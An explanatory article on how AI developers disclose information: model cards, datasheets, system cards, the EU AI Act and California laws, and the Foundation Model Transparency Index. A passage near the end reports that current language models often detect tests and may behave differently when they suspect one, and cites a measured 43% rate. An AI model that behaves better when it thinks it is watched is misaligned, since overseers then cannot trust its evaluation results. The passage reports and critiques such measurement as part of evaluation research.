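# Model Cards, Datasheets and Transparency Indices: How AI Developers Disclose to Users

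## Why users know less than developers, and what makes developers disclose

Model cards, datasheets and transparency indices help people learn about AI models that others built. A model card is a structured document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses, test results and limits. A datasheet describes how a dataset was created and what it should be used for. A transparency index scores companies on how much of this information they publish. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has come from Stanford University since 2023.

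Model cards, datasheets and transparency indices exist because developers know much more about their models than users do. A developer here is the company or group that builds and releases a model, and a user is anyone who relies on a model built by someone else.

The developer of a large language model, the most common kind of foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), can see the training data, the computing bill, every test result, including the bad ones, and logs of how people use the model after release. A downstream developer, such as a firm building a customer-service assistant on the model, can test the model's answers, but only at its own expense and on the cases it thinks of. An end user of that assistant sees one answer at a time and may not know whose model produced it. Open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters for anyone to download,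 give outsiders only some of the developer's information, because nobody can simply read the training data off the parameters. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the Index team's summary of its 2025 edition, describes three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, as "quite opaque".

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. George Akerlof worked out the consequences in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as his example. Sellers know whether their cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. This lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, no cars are sold, even though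 many people would have bought a good car at a fair price.

AI models are only partly like Akerlof's used cars, which buyers can't judge as well as sellers can. Anyone can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes decent French. But users can't easily find out whether it saw the test questions during training, or how it fails on one medical query in ten thousand, so on those points they are in roughly the same position as Akerlof's buyers.

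### The unravelling argument

In Akerlof's basic model, sellers cannot prove the quality of their products. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, considered sellers who can. Suppose a seller may publish the truth about a product or keep quiet, but may not lie. The seller of the best product publishes, since buyers would otherwise assume it was average. The remaining undisclosed products are now slightly worse on average, so buyers will pay less for them, and the seller of the next best product gains by publishing too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by publishing. If it held for AI models, there would be little need for a disclosure law, because developers would disclose out of self-interest.

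For example, five sellers might have products worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Buyers pay full value for a product if its seller discloses that value, and otherwise pay the average value of all the undisclosed products. If no one discloses, that average is 50, so the sellers of the products worth 75 and 100 disclose. The remaining three products average 25, so the seller of the one worth 50 discloses. The last two average 12.5, so the seller of the one worth 25 discloses. Disclosing makes no difference to the last seller, because buyers now know that an undisclosed product is worth 0.

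If disclosure costs 30 and undisclosed products again start at a price of 50, the seller of the product worth 100 still gains by disclosing (100 − 30 = 70), but the seller of the product worth 75 does not (75 − 30 = 45). Once the first seller discloses, the price of undisclosed products falls to 37.5, so the second seller does better by disclosing too. That price then drops to 25. The seller of the product worth 50 would net only 20 by disclosing, so no one else discloses. The remaining products, worth 0, 25 and 50, all sell for 25, which is their correct average value, but buyers cannot tell which is which.

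The optimistic prediction that sellers will disclose voluntarily depends on four conditions. Disclosure must be inexpensive. Buyers or someone else must be able to check the claims, or every seller would claim a score of 100. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, since a seller who never ran the test has no result to report. Finally, buyers must distrust sellers who stay silent.

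*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that last condition in a laboratory, under rules that guaranteed the other three. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the other player, the receiver, or says nothing. Showing it is free, lying is impossible, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen a number. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer they come to the truth, and senders earn more the higher the guess. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher shows it, and receivers guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

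Instead, senders showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average, so the senders were not confused about the game. A sender holding a 2 does better by hiding it whenever the receiver's guess after silence is above 2. The experimenters judged that many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence without repeated feedback on their guesses.

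If the buyers in the example behave this way, they keep paying 50 for a silent seller's product however many good sellers have disclosed. Sellers whose products are worth 0 or 25 then gain by staying silent, even when disclosure costs nothing. A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### How well AI models fit the conditions

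The assumption that disclosure costs little is most doubtful for training data. A list of sources is easy to type up, but rivals and copyright lawyers will read it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over a disclosure law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI has an interest in making this argument, but if it is even partly right, the version of the example in which disclosure costs 30 applies, and some respectable developers will stay silent along with the bad ones.

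Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims more easily than others. They can rerun a published test if the developer describes it well enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to do this, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Claims about the training data itself are harder still to check, because usually only the developer holds the data.

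On some topics, buyers can't tell whether the developer has the information. A developer certainly knows roughly how much computing power it used, but it may never have measured how its model affects its customers' employees. Buyers can't distinguish an effect that nobody measured from one that somebody is hiding.

Most end users, like the laboratory receivers who got no feedback, seldom learn what a missing item would have contained, so they have little chance to learn to distrust silence. Firms that buy models to build on are better placed because their purchasing staff can ask questions and switch suppliers. Consistent with this, Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, but the evidence is weak because there were only four such companies.

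AI companies still leave some information undisclosed, and some disclose much more than others. Stanford HAI attributes these differences to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to any incentive common to the industry. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least.

The alternative is to require disclosure by law. Developers who would rather stay silent then have to disclose, even if buyers aren't suspicious. But a legal duty doesn't make claims easier to check or reduce the burden of disclosure. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much detail to demand and who gets to see it. In the European Union, the detail goes mostly to regulators.

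### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to every provider of a "general-purpose AI model", which is roughly the Act's term for the developer of a foundation model. The European Commission's *Article 53* text, as consolidated in July 2026, sorts information by recipient:

- Authorities can request technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. The authorities are the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and its national counterparts.
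- Downstream developers must receive enough to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.
- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models owe only the public summary, unless the model falls into the Act's top category, "systemic risk". (Every developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law.)

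A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the first two items, and a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Code comes with a *Model Documentation Form* on which tick-boxes show who is to receive each entry. Some examples:

| Entry on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, general architecture | yes | yes | yes |
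| Number of parameters | to two significant figures | broad range | broad range |
| Types and provenance of data | yes | yes | yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | yes | yes | no |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | yes | yes | no |
| Computing power used for training | to two significant figures | order of magnitude | no |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | no | no | yes |

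The downstream developer learns how to integrate the model and what it is for, but little about how it was made. The form has no field for test results. A downstream developer who needs them can ask the model's developer, and the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web edition of this part of the Code, sets a 14-day limit for the answer, barring exceptional circumstances. The downstream developer is entitled only to what it needs to understand the model for its own product and to comply with the Act, and the model's developer may still protect its trade secrets.

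Authorities also receive information only on request. They must state a legal basis and a purpose, and keep what they receive confidential. The public has no right to see the form, and the Code only encourages its signatories to consider publishing some of it.

The training summary is the document the public can demand. Developers must use the European Commission's template, which covers the model, its data sources and how the data was processed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that scraped the web must name its crawlers, say when it collected the data and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). It must also say whether it trained on data from users of its own products. The developer must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model,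 by the day the model goes on the EU market.

To protect trade secrets, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to disclose little about licensed data and nothing about the exact mix of sources. They have to give the total size of the data only within one of three very broad ranges. The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether any particular work was in the training data. The summaries are meant mainly for copyright holders, although the Commission also hopes that downstream developers will use them to judge how diverse the data are. They do not include how often a model gets things wrong.

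These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Downstream developers also have their own channel for complaining about poor documentation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

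The best evidence of how companies have responded comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has been searching for the public summaries and grading them. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template, though Microsoft did not claim to follow it.

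They scored these five against 242 weighted criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can access, understand and act on it). Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, came top with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document got 33% and 25%. Its response to the template's question about training on public data was the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". One person did the scoring and a second verified it, so the scores are careful readings rather than independent measurements. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires so little information about such data.

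In the first week of August, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and gave them average grades of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Several were hard to find; OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. That list is most of what a newspaper or novelist would need from a summary when deciding whether to object.

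By the autumn, the AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed another 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but do not. These figures cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models. All six companies from the January search now have at least one summary on the list, but none has a grade above C+ for transparency or above C for usefulness, while small and publicly funded developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have As.

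The timing suggests that the threat of fines got developers to publish documents after a year of obligation without fines had not. Other causes may have contributed, since companies released many new models over the same months and the lab presumably got better at searching. The threat seems to have done much less so far to improve the documents' quality. The lab thinks most developers are ticking boxes, and according to the tracker's page, the AI Office is now investigating whether developers are complying with the summary requirement.

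### California

One of California's two disclosure laws, AB 2013, covers training data and has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer of a generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering twelve listed topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists among these topics the sources of the data, the dates of collection, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. The act requires only public disclosure, with no confidential file for regulators or separate package for downstream developers, and it has no penalty clause of its own. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called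 the act "modest on its face".

xAI sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argues that the act takes its trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, contrary to the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in the words that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes. That ruling says xAI had not shown it was likely to win; it does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

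xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief of 22 July supported disclosure. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that backs the law, expected the appeal court's opinion before the end of 2026 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The law has stayed in force during the appeal, but a ruling for xAI would put other compulsory summaries of training data in the United States in doubt.

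SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risk and applies to far fewer companies. As enacted in September 2025, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets.

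The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that a large developer uses internally. The public receives neither. Downstream developers have no separate channel and have to rely on the public report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 gives buyers some reason to trust such statements without checking them. A developer may put the information the act requires about each model into a model card or a system card, the longer report that many companies already publish when they release a model.

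## What model cards, datasheets and system cards contain

Before model cards, people usually learned about a model's faults from users after its release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish this kind of result themselves at release, in a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The paper includes two completed examples, the simpler of which is for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

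### The nine sections of a model card

Under *Model Details*, the developer gives its name, the model's version, date, type and licence, and an address for questions. A user who hears of a bug can then check whether it affects their version. *Intended Use* helps users decide whether the model suits their purpose by listing the tasks and users the developer had in mind and the uses it advises against, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. The smile detector is intended for fun applications, such as putting cartoon smiles on photos, and for describing pictures to blind people. It is unsuitable for judging emotions because the people who labelled the pictures recorded only what each face looked like.

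*Factors* covers whatever could make the model work badly for a particular user, such as who is in the picture, the camera or the light. The developer lists every factor it expects to matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the expected factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity. The researchers tested only age and gender, because those had labels in CelebA, the public collection of celebrity photographs they used.

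In *Metrics*, the developer names the kinds of error it counted and explains why it chose them, so that users know which mistakes the figures cover. *Evaluation Data* identifies the test material so that users can judge how closely it resembles their own. *Training Data* does the same for the material the model learned from. *Quantitative Analyses* contains the results, which show how often the model is wrong and for whom.

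In the *Ethical Considerations* section, the developer explains whether it used sensitive data, whether the model could influence decisions about health or safety, who might be harmed, and what it did to reduce the risks. *Caveats and Recommendations* covers what the developer left untested, which on the smile detector's card includes race and skin type.

Two of the sections let developers withhold information, and the format is most lenient about training data, which developers have the strongest reason to keep private. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques under *Model Details*. They thought a full *Training Data* section might be impossible if the data were proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, and in that case they asked for basic facts, such as how the data divide between groups of people. They used this exception in their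 own second example, a classifier of toxic comments, whose training data they describe as proprietary before briefly naming some sources.

### Results by group

The main novelty of the model card was disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups or conditions. For the smile detector, the researchers calculated four error rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model calls smiling.
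- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

All four lay between 4% and 14%, but the card's bar charts show that the model's errors vary by group. A user who saw only one overall figure would probably think the model adequate for a photo app. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men whom the model labels as smiling are not. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, which means the model misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience, and that it would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, as in an app that picks out happy moments.

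An invented example shows why the card needs to report several rates rather than one average. Suppose a detector labels 4% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of real smiles, whoever is in the picture. Among 1,000 photos of a group in which half the people smile, it labels 470 as smiling, and 20 of those labels (about 4%) are wrong. Among 1,000 photos of a group in which only a quarter smile, it labels 255 as smiling, and 30 of those labels (about 12%) are wrong. This share of wrong "smiling" labels, called the false discovery rate, is higher for the second group even though overall accuracy is also higher, at 94.5% compared with 93% for the first. The false discovery rates differ only because the groups smile at different frequencies, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model performs worse on a group's faces. Users need the other rates to find out.

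Different people care about different error rates. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few missed targets and the people being watched want few false alarms. They recommend publishing all the rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

The problem with older men appears only in an intersectional evaluation, one that combines age and gender. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women and Black people, but overlooked that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so a Black woman had no chance of a job. Similarly, three commercial systems for classifying gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. If darker-skinned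 women made up 5% of a test set and the error rate for everyone else was 1%, the average error would be only 2.6%. Combined groups are also smaller, which makes their error rates less certain, so the smile detector's card includes 95% confidence intervals.

The toxicity card compares two versions of a classifier from Perspective API, a comment-moderation service. The researchers tested both on artificial sentences in which they swapped one identity term for another. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and version 5 treated the terms much more equally. Users had already run into the fault in version 1. Mitchell and colleagues thought developers might find such faults sooner if every release came with a card.

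Google has used model cards much as *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed. Its *Face Detection* card breaks down results by perceived gender presentation, age and skin tone, and by the size and angle of the face. It also provides the raw results for download.

### Datasheets

A model card has room for only a little information about data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed a separate document to describe a dataset, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. A datasheet answers questions about seven stages in the life of a dataset. One of the paper's examples covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs released in 2007 for research on face recognition.

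| Stage | Questions (shortened) | Answers for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose was the dataset created? | To study face recognition in uncontrolled conditions; the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person |
| Composition | How many instances are there? Does the dataset identify any subpopulations? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Not at first; a later paper estimated that 77.5% were male and 83.5% White |
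| Collection | Did the individuals consent? Were there any ethical reviews? | No, the pictures came from news stories. Unknown |
| Preprocessing | Was any cleaning or labelling done? | Software detected the faces, an operator removed mistakes, and the names came from captions |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used? | High-stakes tasks, such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | Does a copyright licence apply? | No licence, but newspapers own the copyright in the pictures |
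| Maintenance | Who maintains the dataset? Is there an erratum? | The University of Massachusetts hosts it and lists known errors on its website |

The answer about composition states that only 1.57% of the people in these photographs are 20 or younger. A company reading it would learn that the photographs are unsuitable for testing a product for the general public.

Gebru and colleagues wanted a dataset's creators to read every question before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans, and then to answer each one at the relevant stage. Someone who has to write down whether people consented may decide to ask them. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets. Doing so after collection can save time, but it can't change how the data was collected. Answering late can also leave gaps. They compiled their example datasheet from published sources long after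 the dataset's release in 2007, and had to write "Unknown" under ethical review.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the stages. They also reworded questions that invited yes-or-no answers. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

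A completed datasheet can still contain poor answers. One question in the example datasheet is whether anything about the dataset might lead to unfair treatment of some groups. The answer given is that there is minimal risk of harm because the data were already public. That doesn't address the question, since making photographs public doesn't change the fact that most of them show white men or other overrepresented groups. The same datasheet lists this imbalance among the dataset's limitations. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and that the dataset's creators cannot foresee every use.

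### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector does only one task, so its developer can list the ways it fails. Large language models attempt almost anything a user types, from tax questions to computer code, so their developers can't write a short list of intended uses, and there is no single error rate to break down by age or gender.

The products also came to include more than a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A card about the model alone would leave out Fable's safeguards. For products like these, companies publish system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards.

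System cards are far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, *Model Details* and *Training Data* have shrunk to a chapter of about one page called "Model Data and Training". Anthropic is similarly brief on this subject. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

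OpenAI's card has no *Intended Use* chapter. The nearest equivalents are tests of whether the model responds safely to dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. Developers who run a model on their own servers can now try to block a use, which in 2018 they could only advise against, and they report how well the block works.

The parts that correspond to *Factors* and *Quantitative Analyses* are organised mostly by type of danger. In the first nine chapters, the only demographic group with its own heading is users under 18. A hospital that wants to know whether the model gives some patients worse advice will find a chapter on health, but no heading for results by sex, race or language.

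The topics once covered under *Ethical Considerations* have expanded the most. About 50 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning). Another chapter assesses the model's potential for catastrophic harm. The card also has a chapter on OpenAI's internal use of the model, which has no equivalent in the original nine sections.

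Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, has similar priorities. Its summary begins with weapons, automated AI research and the risk of catastrophic misalignment, then covers cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's safety as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. Bias appears alongside usage policy and user wellbeing, with results that Anthropic calls "broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5". Mitchell and colleagues compared groups of people, whereas this summary mostly compares the model with earlier models, which helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade but is less useful to someone who has never seen results for Claude Opus 5.

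The summary includes unfavourable results. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested as an agent. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the product, so they don't measure how often the product would comply.

Anthropic's next card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keeps much the same order. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through it chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and also finds an assessment of the model's welfare.

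### Who chooses the tests

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as good as "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that the format could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended outside audits alongside model cards. A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers by reporting only the tests on which its model does well, or only the settings that suit it.

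Some system cards now include tests by outsiders. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a summary of an evaluation by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) says it drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR based its findings on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. This is better than a developer's word alone, because METR can withhold its approval and publish elsewhere. Still, the developer decides what outsiders may see, and METR refers readers to its own later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

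Even honest results are hard to compare if developers run their tests differently. To make comparison easier without asking developers to fill in another form, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that gathers published scores from many sources, matches different names for the same model or test, and links each score to a description of the test behind it. The tool shows, for example, that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is for the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, and was reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

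For each score, the tool then flags missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the amount of randomness in the model's answers. It also shows how complete the documentation is, whether the score came from the developer or an outsider, and whether other reports of the same test disagree. Researchers and policy staff get different views of the same record.

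Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one of the basic settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, developers had supplied none of these settings and outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time, though this may not hold for results that only one organisation reported. The tool can show which settings are missing, but it can't recover them if nobody published them.

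### Documents that age, and models that suspect a test

AI products change constantly, so a system card can go out of date in a way that a capacitor's printed datasheet doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company issued corrections two days later. Some fixed errors, such as charts labelled "Mythos" that should have read "Fable". Others updated the description of a safeguard on developing frontier language models, which Anthropic had replaced with one that switches to an Opus model. Copies saved on release day were now inaccurate, though the list of changes made the differences easy to find.

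OpenAI deals with changes by publishing more documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two related models, followed the September GPT-6 Astra card on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, appeared on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Downstream developers thus had four documents to track in eleven weeks. The assessment of catastrophic risks began on page 71 of the September card but comes near the front of the November one, so even two cards from the same company are awkward to compare.

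Test results can also be out of date when they are published. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

Unlike the smile detector, current language models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that this limits what its alignment results show. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic tried to measure how often it happens. An investigator used tools that read some of the model's internal states to review transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports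 that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

In the post, a LessWrong user credits Anthropic for publishing the figure but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The card's other alignment results are too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but they may be about right if suspicion only changes how it approaches artificial puzzles. A user cannot tell from the 43% alone which is the case, or how much to discount the results.

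## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies, and what it found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100 for transparency, so that customers can compare them. Without it, a customer choosing between two models could read both system cards, several hundred pages in all, and still not know which company was withholding more. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the index, and three editions have come out since 2023.

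The score measures only what a company makes public, so a model with a high score may still be bad. A developer that publishes poor safety results gets the same point as one that publishes excellent results.

### How a company gets its score

The Index team awards one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them are "upstream" and cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release. The last 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, under what rules, and what the company does when something goes wrong.

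In April 2025 the team invited 23 companies to take part. Each company that agreed worked with the team to choose a flagship model, based on its cost, capabilities and effect on society, and then had four to six weeks to answer all 100 indicators in writing. Seven companies did so. The team wrote reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out, using information those companies had already published. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude did a second search. According to Wan and colleagues, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on an average of 8. It also returned irrelevant passages, so the team had to check everything it found.

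Two team members then scored every indicator separately. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies corrected or added to about 19 answers and gained almost 10 points as a result. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The team published the final scores and the full reports in December 2025. The procedure does not check whether a company's disclosures are true.

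The capabilities indicator shows how the scoring works and how the team raised its standards in 2025. In the first two editions, a developer earned the point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. The team came to think that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were useless to readers, so developers must now list the abilities they deliberately trained for during post-training, the later stage that turns a general model into a usable product. The team's sample answer lists coding, retrieving facts, languages other than English, and using tools.

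Companies earn a point in the Index for identifying the abilities they set out to improve in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies earned it. Anthropic scored 0 for its flagship, Claude 4, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index. Anthropic had written that it trained the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", described the model's two modes of reasoning, and pointed to the parts of its system card on what the model does well. The scorers gave it no point because none of this identifies the abilities it set out to improve.

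Anthropic did get the next point, for publishing test results at release, but not the one after, for releasing the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. A downstream developer could therefore learn that Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but could not reproduce the score exactly or find out whether Anthropic had trained the model especially for such tasks.

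Vague answers also score 0. When asked how it obtains training data, Google replied, "We acquire data using most of these industry methods", without specifying which ones (the full answer is in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*). OpenAI quoted a sentence from its system card about public, partner and user data, and also got 0 (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*). Anthropic got the point with an answer that mentioned its web crawler, paid contractors, users who had opted in and data it generated itself.

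Each indicator is scored yes or no, so the scores don't show partial disclosure. To earn the point for basic properties, a developer must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. Anthropic disclosed the inputs and outputs but received no point, and it argued that the team should either award the point or split the indicator.

A developer can also earn some points by explaining why it has nothing to report. For example, it gets the point for energy use if it says that its cloud supplier holds the figures. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model, but Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, has a perfect score for usage data. Writer and IBM disclosed that they lack this information because other firms deploy their models.

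### The three editions

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | the Index team, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | seven companies; the Index team for six |

Wan and colleagues published their paper on the 2025 edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but no new edition had appeared by early December of that year. The latest scores therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced. The table below lists these scores alongside each company's earlier ones.

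| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 (open weights) | – | 64 | 95 | company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | – | 56 | 72 | company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 (open weights) | 25 | 75 | 66 | company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | company |
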